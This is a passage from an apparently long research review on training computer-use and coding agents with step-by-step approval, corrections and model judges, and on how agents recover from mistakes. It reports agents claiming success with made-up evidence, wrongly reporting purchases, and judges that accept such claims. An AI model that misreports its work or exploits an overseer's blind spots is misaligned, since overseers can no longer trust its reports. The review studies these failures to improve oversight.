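Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately. They add that a step should be safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm, which may severely limit step size for very capable systems. Shah's suggested block of 100 clicks would be too large for a simple booking that takes three, because the block would contain the whole attempt and the overseer would in effect be judging the outcome. His suggestion makes more sense for a long job such as organising a conference.

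### What happens when judges get larger units

Shang and colleagues directly compared several units of scoring. Their judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, divides an attempt into groups of consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal. It scores each action within its group, scores the group's contribution to the task, and multiplies the two scores. If a booking agent reads the menu competently but redundantly, each click may score 0.8 and the group 0.2, so each click ends up with 0.16.

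They tested the judge on actions from desktop tasks that people had labelled good or bad. In the table, $J$ is again the approval rate for good actions minus that for bad ones:

| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal groups, both scores | 81.3% | 87.8% | 26.1% | 0.62 |
| Subgoal groups, action score only | 76.6% | 95.6% | 45.2% | 0.50 |
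| Subgoal groups, group score only | 73.3% | 92.2% | 48.4% | 0.44 |
| Whole attempt as one group | 75.7% | 98.4% | 50.3% | 0.48 |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 73.7% | 97.2% | 52.8% | 0.44 |

Treating the whole attempt as one group made the judge too lenient, and so did cutting it into windows of fixed length. The boundaries seem to matter as well as the size, because a window may contain the end of one subgoal and the beginning of another. The advantage of combining both scores is less certain. All versions used the same cut-off for approval, and multiplying two scores lowers the result, so a stricter cut-off might have helped the versions with only one score.

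This judge normally sees the whole attempt before it finalizes its scores, which MONA wouldn't allow. When Shang and colleagues removed the final stage, in which the judge revises each group's score in light of all the others, accuracy fell only to 79.7%. The judge still had some information about later groups, such as their names, but the result suggests that an overseer who sees everything inside a block and little beyond it can judge nearly as well as one who knows how the attempt ended.

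The scores also helped in training. An agent that learned only from outcomes completed 30.4% of tasks in three desktop applications, and one that also learned from the judge's scores completed 34.5%. Both agents learned from outcomes, so this doesn't show what would happen with the judge's scores alone.

Larger units can overload a judge that must look through many screenshots. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the one screenshot that showed whether an attempt had succeeded, then added others from the same attempt. The model's judgments got worse as they added more screenshots, but adding the same amount of image noise did not have this effect. Their system first writes a short text summary of every step, then examines one screenshot at a time. An overseer of 100-click blocks could use a similar summary to decide which pages to check.

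Finding individual mistakes was still much harder than judging whole attempts. The strongest version of Wan and colleagues' system had an F1 score of 0.749 for whole attempts and 0.457 for wrong steps. Part of this gap is because only about 500 of the 5,634 labelled steps were wrong, and F1 scores tend to be lower for rare events. Based on the published figures, the system approved roughly 96% of correct steps and 57% of wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.39. That would be enough to teach an agent the right steps, unless the approvals of wrong steps are persistent errors.

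None of these tests comes close to Shah's 100 clicks per judgement. Shang and colleagues' agents could take at most 30 steps per attempt during training. For a web agent, their results favour blocks that end when a subgoal does, such as finding a free table or filling in the form. The click that confirms or cancels a reservation should probably be its own step, so that the overseer can judge it before it takes effect.

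## What corrections have done for language-model agents

When the booking agent clicks "Menu", an overseer can give the click a low approval score or can make a *correction* by telling the agent to click "Book" instead. Many experiments train language-model agents on corrections, and far fewer train them on approval alone. A correction contains more information than a score, so an agent that learns to recover when trained on corrections might not learn to do so when trained on approval alone.

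### An expert takes over partway through

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, trained agents to fix software bugs. A student model starts on a bug, and at a random point in the first 30 steps a stronger model, the expert, takes over and finishes the task. The expert receives the student's whole history, with no indication that another model produced it. In one attempt, the student spent 29 steps looking for the bug without success. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

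The researchers kept only attempts whose final fix passed the project's tests, and trained the student only on the expert's steps. The training signal therefore combines the expert's corrections with a check on the outcome. A wrong step by the expert enters the training data only if the final fix still passes the tests.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, this method beat plain imitation of complete expert attempts by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student fixed 39.0% of the bugs after training on 961 takeovers and 961 complete expert attempts, compared with about 34.4% after training on 2,000 complete attempts. Mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone, probably because complete attempts show how to fix a bug directly and takeovers show how to recover after going wrong.

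Lauffer and colleagues also measured covariate shift. They used an embedding model to convert the history at each step into a list of 4,096 numbers, then calculated how far the students' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped until about step 10, rose sharply until step 30 and rose more slowly after that. Both students had already trained on this expert's attempts, so imitating the expert had not prevented the drift. A greater distance doesn't necessarily mean the student is doing badly, since reading the right files in an unusual order would also increase it.

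If this drift matters, students should learn more from late takeovers than from early ones. Students fixed 31.0% of the bugs after training on takeovers in the first few steps and 32.6% after training on takeovers between steps 16 and 30. The difference is only eight bugs, so it is weak evidence that drift matters.

Two changes to the training data had much larger effects. The smaller student's results are from a different set of bugs, SWE-bench Lite:

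| Training data | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Expert's steps, without repetitive attempts | 17% | 40.0% |
| Expert's steps, with repetitive attempts | 11% | 36.4% |
| Student's and expert's steps, without repetitive attempts | 17% | 31.8% |

The repetitive attempts contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. All of them had passed the tests, because some bugs are easy enough to fix despite a long loop. They made up only 8.5% of the smaller student's data, but including them left the student worse than before training. Lauffer and colleagues explain that a loop supplies many nearly identical examples, all pushing the model the same way. An overseer who approves every further look at the menu would have a similar effect.

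Training on the student's own steps removed nearly all of the larger student's gain. This training in effect approves everything the student did before the expert took over, including the mistakes the expert had to repair. The smaller student was unaffected, and the paper doesn't establish why.

### Asking the teacher at every step

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted DAgger to the same kind of task. At each step, a random draw decides whether the student or a stronger teacher acts. Either way, the teacher supplies the step it would take, and the student trains on that. The teacher takes every step in the first round, 80% of the steps in the second and 60% in the last three. Each round trains only on a new batch of attempts, whereas the original DAgger also trains on the teacher's answers from all earlier rounds.

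This is also training by correction, but with a weaker outcome check. Li and colleagues kept attempts that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the fix worked, so the student also learned from the teacher's answers in failed attempts. Their imitation baseline used only the 684 teacher attempts that passed the tests. They tested the students on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks they could run:

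| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of successful teacher attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One takeover by the teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

*On-policy distillation* is closer to approval than to correction. The student writes text unaided, and the teacher scores it by comparing the probability the teacher assigns to it with the probability the student assigned. Li and colleagues' formulation reinforces each piece of text according to its own score, as myopic optimisation does. The 8-billion-parameter student improved from 7.7% to 26.2%, so step-by-step scores from an imperfect teacher can produce a much more useful agent. However, these scores measure resemblance to the teacher's behaviour, whereas a MONA overseer forecasts how useful a step will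 be, so the mistakes an agent can exploit are different.

Corrections outperformed these scores by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger one. The comparison also changed who acted during training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the signal. With about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student fixed 20% of a 100-task subset after mixed training and 13% after distillation. Li and colleagues attribute this early gap to weak students reaching unproductive states, where there is little worth reinforcing for the teacher.

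They also measured how much the student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student reached by itself. Under imitation, this disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under mixed training, it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this if mixed training reduced covariate shift, although a student that agrees with the teacher may also make the teacher's mistakes.

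Li and colleagues write that their method improves recovery, but they never start an agent from a wrong step and measure what it does. Their evidence comes from a language model's sorting of failed attempts by cause. Among the smaller student's attempts that ended without a submission, 22.7% failed through repetitive loops after mixed training, compared with 44.3% after distillation. Few attempts ended without a submission, so these percentages represent only about two and three attempts out of 466, compared with about 36 before training. Learning from the teacher therefore seems to remove most such loops, but the counts are too small to show which method removes more.

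The training also contains few states that the student reaches by continuing for several steps after its own mistake. With the teacher taking 60% of the steps, the chance that the student takes all of the next five after an error is $0.4^5$, or about 1%, so the student mostly trains on mistakes that the teacher interrupts early. Letting the student act alone for up to 40 steps before one takeover produces more of these later states, but that version fixed fewer bugs.

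### Whose mistakes the corrections repair

Computer-use agents can also learn from corrections. *UI-TARS* (2025), which describes a model that operates a computer through its graphical interface, pairs wrong actions with corrected ones. The first training stage, ordinary fine-tuning, uses only the corrected action. The second, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes the corrected action more likely and the wrong one less likely, so it also uses the agent's own action as a negative example, much as a rejection does.

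A mistaken correction could do more harm in the second stage. If an annotator replaces a correct click on "Book" with "Menu", fine-tuning adds a bad example, while DPO also lowers the probability of the correct click. *GUITAR* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter versions of UI-TARS before and after DPO and finds that the states where they failed most often largely overlapped. It concludes that DPO shifts failures between states without improving all states equally, but it compared only one pair of models.

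Bu and colleagues found that it matters whose mistakes the corrections repair. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model with different corrections or none, and tested it both on ordinary tasks and from states that followed an agent's mistake:

| Training data | Completed after a mistake | Completed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 10% corrections of human mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% |
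| 10% corrections of agents' mistakes | 19.5% | 18.8% |

People mostly make immediately obvious slips, such as clicking the wrong button, while agents also misjudge the plan or their progress. The agents' mistakes came from three models other than the student, so corrections can help even if the mistakes aren't the student's own.

To make these corrections, Bu and colleagues had a model find the error in a failed attempt and write advice based on other attempts at the same task. Another model then restarted from the error with that advice. Two more models judged the steps and discarded those that looked wrong. They agreed with human judges about 89% and 91% of the time. Approval therefore only filtered the steps, and the student learned from the corrections that remained. It saw the earlier mistakes in its history but did not learn to repeat them.

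Other work trains parts of the skill separately. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) has models practise spotting a wrong action, reversing it, and trying again with knowledge of what went wrong. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes a variant that inserts a wrong tool call and its result into the agent's history, then trains the agent on the step an expert would have taken without the mistake. The agent learns to carry on despite the mistake but doesn't practise undoing it.

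### When the teacher is weak or wrong

Neither Lauffer and colleagues nor Li and colleagues varied how reliable their teacher was, and Li and colleagues name this as a limitation. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) measured how good a teacher's next steps were in histories where the student had made a mistake and not yet fixed it. The table shows how often these steps were appropriate:

| What the teacher had to continue | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-14B student |
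|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it wrote the whole step | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| The student's reasoning | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| The reasoning and half of the student's action | 56.2% | 60.2% |

Even in the best case, about one in five or six corrections was inappropriate in the states where the agent needs to learn recovery. The table also suggests that a teacher who follows the student's reasoning is more likely to continue the student's mistake. An overseer who reads an agent's reasons for opening the menu might have the same problem, though judging reasoning is less constraining than continuing it.

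*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects to DAgger's assumption that the teacher is right at every step, since many actions turn out right or wrong only later. The paper's method filters out the teacher's errors. If such a filter uses later results, adding it to MONA would let outcomes influence approval.

Discarding a teacher's guidance on problems it got wrong may also waste useful information. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) varied the weight of this guidance in training a student on maths problems. The student averaged 55.0% on three competition tests with full weight, 55.5% with none and 56.4% with a reduced weight. These gaps are small, and maths problems don't involve actions with outside effects, such as cancelling a reservation.

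*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) tested agents guided by imperfect vision-language models in six environments. When the teacher took some steps but the learner did not train directly on them, performance collapsed, even with a rule-based teacher. A helper who steps in whenever the booking agent opens the menu may therefore teach the agent nothing unless training also reinforces the helper's click. Giving more weight to teacher steps that turned out well brought no consistent benefit.

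A teacher's own success rate is a poor guide to how well it teaches. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), several teachers each supplied 8,100 successful attempts at the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest at solving tasks alone but produced the best students. Its advantage didn't come from showing more recoveries. It remained the best teacher after the researchers removed attempts with error messages. Its longest attempts, which contained more errors, also produced a slightly worse student than its shortest ones (5.2% compared with 6.0%). Since all the attempts had succeeded, the experiment can't show how much harm a weak teacher's failures would do.

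### How often agents recover

Agents often correct their own mistakes without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 mistakes in 1,259 recorded attempts. The agents corrected 54.8% of them on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps, although one recovery took 78. The web attempts came from a different agent and had no screenshots for the annotators to check, so the lower rate doesn't prove that recovery is harder on websites.

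Correcting only some mistakes did not seem to help. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every mistake, 18.0% of those in which they corrected some and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. Part of this gap probably arises because agents have fewer mistakes to correct on easy tasks. Still, the gap fits the earlier recovery model, in which a single uncorrected mistake can make the agent fail the task.

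Recovery rates vary widely between models. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its mistakes and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. In tests of conversations with tool use, *ReflectPO* (2026) found that the much smaller Qwen3-8B corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps, and that it corrected every mistake in 14.2% of the attempts that contained any. The paper's method adds examples of recovery to reinforcement learning.

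Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, tested recovery under more controlled conditions. They restored a phone to the state just before or just after another agent's first mistake, gave the tested model the history, and let it continue. These are the results for some of the models on 312 cases:

| Model | Completed from just before the mistake | Completed from just after it |
|---|---|---|
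| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.3% | 61.5% |

A single mistake hurt the performance of the smaller models much more than that of the larger 2026 models. Lim and colleagues included only recoverable mistakes, so dead ends could not explain the failures.

They also compared rewinding, which returns the agent to the state before the mistake, with correction, which takes one step for the agent and then lets it continue. When the mistake came in the first three steps, rewinding raised the success rate by 8.8 points, while a corrective step from a successful recovery did no better than one from a failed recovery. When the mistake came after at least seven steps, rewinding added 3.4 points and a step from a successful recovery added 5.9. A single good correction therefore seems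 most valuable when the agent is well into a task.

### Whether past mistakes still cause new ones

In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, errors in the history made new errors more likely unless the model reasoned at length before answering. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect after 100 turns when every earlier answer was correct, so a long history alone doesn't explain the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the history helped.

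Those were models from 2025. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites the finding but studies other causes of error, and no one seems to have repeated the original experiment on the leading models of 2026. The phone tests suggest that some newer models cope well with one inherited mistake. But those tests changed the state of the phone as well as the history, and they don't show whether a long record of mistakes would still mislead the newer models.

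The protective effect of reasoning is also less clear on phones than in the adding task. After a mistake, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 45.0% of 80 tasks with reasoning and 27.5% without it, while Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 27.5% with reasoning and 41.3% without it. Lim and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only models that learned to reason while operating such interfaces. But some models that did worse with reasoning may have had a problem that wasn't specific to recovering from mistakes. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B completed 17.5% of the tasks after a mistake and the ordinary version 30.0%, but the gap was even larger when both started from the beginning.

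Correcting one mistake may help an agent correct later ones. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that had already recovered from one mistake corrected 76.0% of later mistakes of the same type and 47.5% of those of other types. The agents may have reused what worked the first time, or the types of mistake they made repeatedly may simply have been easier to correct.

Removing mistakes from the history helped in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, where the errors existed only in the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that doing so can cause harm when the agent has also stored a wrong value in its environment. For example, if a booking form contains the wrong date but the agent's cleaned history says the date is right, the agent has no reason to check the form.

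### Approval models for web and phone agents

A few projects train models to approve or reject individual steps. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) introduced one for web agents. According to Dihan and colleagues, it turns the task and the first page into a checklist of subgoals, then scores each proposed action by how much it contributes to them. They use it to choose among actions before running one, which guides the agent without changing its policy. A checklist for booking a table would probably not include leaving the menu page, so the scorer would have to infer that going back brings the agent closer to the booking form.

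The *Web-Shepherd* benchmark tests whether a scoring model ranks the preferred action above four others. It also measures how often the model does this at every step of an attempt, which is much harder. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, would get every step of a ten-step attempt right only 35% of the time.

Step rewards that use fixed rules can penalise recovery by accident. *TGPO* (2025) gives a web agent 1 for an action that has the expected effect and subtracts 1 if the agent returns to an earlier state. It also adds a progress score, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the sum of the steps taken so far and the steps still needed. Suppose these parts have equal weight and the home page counts as an earlier state. Going back to it from the restaurant's menu page then scores 3/5 for progress, 1 for having the expected effect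 and −1 for returning, for a total of 0.6. Scrolling to the desserts scores 3/6 for progress and 1 for having the expected effect, for a total of 1.5, so the agent learns to keep scrolling.

*OpAgent* (2026) also uses rules to score each step of a web agent, but it combines these scores with a reward for the outcome, which can counteract a mistaken step score.

An approval model can also be strict or lenient depending on how its developers train it. *Q-Reflector* (2026) tested two versions of a step judge, trained in the same two stages but in opposite orders, on 1,082 phone actions. One version accepted 86.8% of the good actions and rejected 76.1% of the bad ones, while the other accepted 75.0% and rejected 87.4%. The difference between the approval rates for good and bad actions, $J$, is about 0.63 for the first judge and 0.62 for the second. By Rad and colleagues' formula, an agent that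 starts out making many mistakes should learn faster from the stricter judge, even though that judge's overall accuracy is slightly lower.

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary steps is a poor guide to its accuracy on recovery steps. Lim and colleagues tested a reward model for phone agents that picked the better of two actions 90.4% of the time on a standard test. They then gave it pairs of actions from agents partway through tasks, most of them after a mistake. To decide which action was better, they had twelve agents continue from each one and counted how many completed the task. The reward model chose correctly in 49.0% of all pairs and 44.4% of those that followed a mistake, so it did no better than guessing. Its training data contained errors inserted into correct attempts, which did not prepare it for the situations agents get themselves into.

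### Training a phone agent on fallible approval

Lim and colleagues used this same reward model to train an agent, which makes theirs the closest experiment to the dispute between Shah and Kokotajlo. A 4-billion-parameter model proposed several actions for a recorded phone screen, the reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring actions more likely. The researchers didn't carry out the actions during training, so no later result could affect a score. This is myopic optimisation with approval from a fallible model. They varied the states in which the agent practised:

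| States used in training | Completed from the start | Completed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary steps only | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| States just after a first mistake | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 40% ordinary, 35% just after a mistake, 25% just before | 27.7% | 26.2% |

The agent that practised only ordinary steps got worse at recovery, while the one that practised only after mistakes got better at recovery and slightly worse at the rest of the task. The agent that practised a mixture of the two improved at both. None of these agents became useless, and the choice of training states made a large difference even though the same unreliable model gave the approval.

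Surprisingly, a reward model that did no better than guessing on recovery steps could still teach an agent to recover. Its test contained difficult choices between two plausible actions, so the model may still have rejected obviously bad ones. The agent may also have learned when to stop, because the states that Lim and colleagues collected were labeled for whether the task was already complete. The improvement may also be due to chance. The percentages match a test of 65 cases, in which the best recovery training raised completed tasks from 14 to 20.

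A model gave the approval, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn from people's lapses of attention. The reward reported during training rose by similar amounts in every run, including the one in which the agent became worse at recovering from mistakes, so developers who monitor only that reward could miss such a decline.

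## What human labels of web agents' trajectories show

Shah's booking agent is a thought experiment, but several research groups have reviewed large numbers of whole attempts by real web agents and compared their own verdicts with those of model judges. These agents were trained by methods other than step-by-step approval, so the labels are indirect evidence about the dispute.

### Three questions about 1,302 attempts

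*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by agents built on four language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five existing benchmarks and ranged from shopping and posting on a forum to updating records in office software. Six researchers who work on web agents read each attempt step by step, with the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. They then judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it looped through actions that made no progress.

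A second annotator reviewed the GPT-4o agent's attempts at one of the benchmarks and agreed with the first in 89.3% of cases about whether the agent had succeeded. If both made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong about 6% of the time. But a mistake that both make doesn't lower their agreement, so the agreement rate can't be used to detect persistent errors that experts share.

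### Loops in half of the attempts

For each model judge, Lù and colleagues published the share of human-labelled loops, side effects and successes that it found, and how often it was right when it reported one. Only one set of totals fits all these figures. For the 1,106 attempts in the test set, they imply the following rates:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Succeeded | Contained a loop | Had a side effect |
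|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (shops, forums, maps) | 310 | 38% | 37% | 7% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 276 | 29% | 46% | 10% |
| AssistantBench (live websites) | 108 | 7% | 46% | 3% |
| WorkArena (basic office tasks) | 64 | 58% | 34% | 3% |
| WorkArena++ (longer office tasks) | 348 | 15% | 78% | 5% |
| All | 1,106 | 27% | 53% | 7% |

Loops were more than twice as common in the longer office tasks as in the basic ones. But an agent that loops can still succeed. If the booking agent visited the menu three times and then booked the table, an annotator would record both a loop and a success.

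The totals don't show how many looping attempts succeeded, because the 811 failed attempts could contain all 584 loops. The labels are public, so anyone could count them. A high share of successes would fit Shah's picture of an inefficient agent that eventually completes the task. A low share would suggest that loops are hard to leave, or that agents mostly loop on tasks they couldn't have completed anyway.

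### What model judges get wrong

Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges that read each attempt after it ended. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge marked as successful had failed.

Precision is low partly because most attempts failed. A judge based on GPT-4o approved 83% of the successful attempts and about 13% of the failed ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.70. The fixed rules that the benchmarks normally use approved 56% of the successes and 4% of the failures, for a $J$ of 0.52. One rule accepted only the name of a national park, so it rejected a full sentence that named the right park.

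A $J$ of 0.70 is enough to teach an agent, provided the agent doesn't learn to produce the failures that the judge approves. Some of those failures look easy to reproduce. In one attempt, the agent opened a product in the first row of a page but wrote that it was the one in the second row, and the judge accepted the claim. In another, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal, but the agent only put it in the cart, and the judge still reported a purchase.

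The judges were fairly good at noticing loops. GPT-4o found 97% of the attempts that contained one and wrongly reported a loop in about 26% of the rest. They were much worse at noticing side effects. GPT-4o found 92% of the attempts with side effects, but only by flagging more than three quarters of all attempts. No judge had a $J$ above about 0.26 on the side-effect question, which is the one that matters most for purchases, messages and other actions that an agent can't undo.

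### Newer judges and 800 hours of human work

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently read each of 1,128 attempts, some 100 steps long, and all three agreed on 75%. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the others. They discarded 109 attempts, which left 1,019. The labeling and review took about 800 hours, or roughly 43 minutes per attempt.

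Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 attempts labeled with this procedure, mostly ones that the annotators had disagreed about, and found 18 with the wrong label.

The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict on 89.7% of the attempts, but on only 69.7% of a subset of 284 hard ones. About 70% of the hard attempts had failed, so a judge that rejected everything would have done as well on them. Across all the judges, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and two thirds of all mistakes were approvals of an unfinished task.

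The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Removing only the reasoning changed 11.6%, and changing which screenshots the judges saw changed 5–7%. A judge can therefore believe an agent's confident closing claim even when the screen contradicts it.

Two more results separate independent errors from persistent ones. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same attempt, with some randomness in its output, 6–9% of its verdicts changed, so some of its errors are independent. But a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, so most of their mistakes are shared. If each had made independent mistakes 10% of the time, the vote would have been right in about 97% of cases.

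### Mistakes that agents undid

Sun and colleagues also graded the successful attempts, and these grades are the closest thing to a count of mistakes that agents undid. An attempt got half marks for *alignment* if the agent did one or two minor things that the task didn't call for and that had no lasting effect, such as accidentally clicking on an advertisement or temporarily adding an item to a cart. Of the 439 successful attempts that were graded, 59 (13%) got half marks and the rest got full marks.

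Opening a restaurant's menu and going back would not count here, because it changes nothing on the site, but it would lower the attempt's grade for *efficiency*. In one of the guidelines' examples, which is very close to Shah's story, an attempt deserves half marks for efficiency because it opens a wrong menu before the right one.

The 13% is not a recovery rate. It leaves out failed attempts, in which agents may have undone some mistakes and missed others.

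Model judges also had trouble with these grades. GPT-5.5 did best on alignment, with an average accuracy of 58.7% across the two grades, compared with 50% for a judge that always gave full marks. This result and the *AgentRewardBench* results on side effects suggest that a model overseer would be least reliable on actions that change something the user cares about. Developers who use one for approval should probably have people check those steps.

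### A right answer from a flawed run

A verdict on a whole attempt doesn't identify the steps that went wrong. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a question-answering system in which one model, the coordinator, passes smaller questions to worker models. The coordinator first asked for notable American character actors, and a worker searched four times and answered "Charlie Chaplin". The coordinator asked the same question again, and after four more searches the worker answered "Marlon Brando", which didn't help either.

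The coordinator then asked who owned the radio station KWPW and learned that it was Bill McCutcheon. When the coordinator asked whether he was an actor, the worker described him as a software engineer in its reasoning but answered "yes". The coordinator gave "Bill McCutcheon" as its final answer, which was correct.

The trajectory labeled "success" included eight wasted searches and a check whose conclusion contradicted its reasoning. The label doesn't show that the coordinator recovered from the wasted searches by giving up on a useless question, while nobody corrected the faulty check, which happened to do no harm. An overseer who scored each step could reject the searches and the check but approve the change of question.

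People who label single steps first have to agree on what counts as a mistake, and projects define it differently. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers agents that search for information, annotators mark one critical step per failed attempt, with a range of nearby steps that also count as correct answers. These labels locate the cause of a failure but don't show how many mistakes the agent made. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators of computer-use attempts mark both the step that caused a failure and the first step at which it became visible. Bang and colleagues told an error-detection model to ignore actions that were "merely suboptimal". Under that rule, the model would probably not flag the click on "Menu".

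### Where web agents leave the successful route

Software can also record what an agent's steps achieve, without human labels. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 1,800 tasks. A program behind each site tracks which page the agent has open, which items it has looked at and what it has learned about them. The program also has a shortest route for each task.

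Three small agents completed between 34% and 37% of the tasks, but they failed at different points. UI-TARS found the right item in 49% of the tasks and finished 74% of those, while GUI-Owl found it in only 43% but finished 79%. A much stronger agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 85% of the tasks with about 14 actions each, compared with 35 for UI-TARS. The best current agents therefore probably loop less often than those in *AgentRewardBench*, which used models from 2024 and early 2025.

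To find where attempts went wrong, Chung and colleagues matched failed attempts with successful ones at the same task and looked for the last state both had visited. When the failed attempt went wrong after that state, its first different step was most often opening the wrong item's page (33–79% of cases, depending on the agent).

An agent can usually undo opening the wrong page easily. It fails because it doesn't go back, or because it goes back and then makes another bad choice. The last state shared by the successful and failed attempts is where they diverged, but the failed attempt may still have been recoverable well after that point.

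In some failed attempts, the agent reached the point where the successful attempt ended but kept going. GUI-Owl and another small agent, Fara, spent 48% of these extra actions moving between pages. OpenAI's agent spent 64% of its extra actions opening item pages and 32% running new searches. Each of these actions could look reasonable to an overseer who judged it in isolation, so approving them would produce the busy but unproductive agent that Kokotajlo described.

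Some tasks include near-copies of the right item that differ only in a detail shown on the item's own page, such as the seller. The agent may have to open several wrong pages before it finds the right one, and an annotator who already knows the answer might mark those clicks as mistakes. The distance $d(s)$ from the first section has the same flaw, because it counts the steps needed by someone who knows where everything is. In these tasks, a fair overseer has to judge each click by what the agent knew at the time.

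### How coding agents lose their way

The most detailed labels of mistakes and recoveries come from agents that work with typed commands instead of web pages. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 attempts at programming and system administration tasks, with more than 63,000 steps. The agents used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised them for every failed attempt. Their agreement was between 0.78 and 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

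For each of the 1,184 failures, the annotators looked for the *decisive error*, the mistake that led to the failure. They also marked the *lock-in*, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first outward sign of trouble. The median failed attempt lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the failures had locked in by about step 12, and half had shown a sign of trouble by about step 16.

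Most agents had little time to correct the decisive error. The median gap between the error and lock-in was one step, though in 239 attempts it was more than ten. Lock-in means only that the annotators saw no recovery afterwards, so a better agent might still have completed the task from there.

In one attempt, the agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent treated the empty output as success. It then built a website in the wrong place and got its first error message at step 23. Shah recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each step, but here the overseer would have seen the same empty output that misled the agent.

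Of the successful attempts, 71% contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Every failed attempt contained a decisive error, so about 1,617 of the 1,794 attempts contained an error, and 27% of those 1,617 still succeeded. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps.

Successful and failed agents saw error messages and similar signals about equally often. Before lock-in, 92% of the successful agents responded to at least one signal, compared with 37% of the failed ones. The annotators worked backwards from a known outcome, which may have made them more likely to see a response in the successful attempts, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

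After lock-in, the failed agents mostly kept working:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed attempts | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up | 18% | 2 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Running checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 8 |

Shah's agent detects that it is on the wrong page and identifies what to do about it. The agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected an error but misidentified its cause. A booking agent might similarly find that no table is available, attribute this to the time it picked, and try one time after another when its actual mistake was choosing the wrong restaurant.

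Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognise a lost attempt without seeing how it ended, as MONA's overseer must. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the first part of an attempt and judged whether it had already passed lock-in. Its flags were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the lost attempts when given just the task's name and 29% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten before lock-in. An overseer who compares two possible next steps has an easier job, but the result still suggests that overseers need the full instructions, since many mistakes are recognisable only to someone who knows the requirement they violate.

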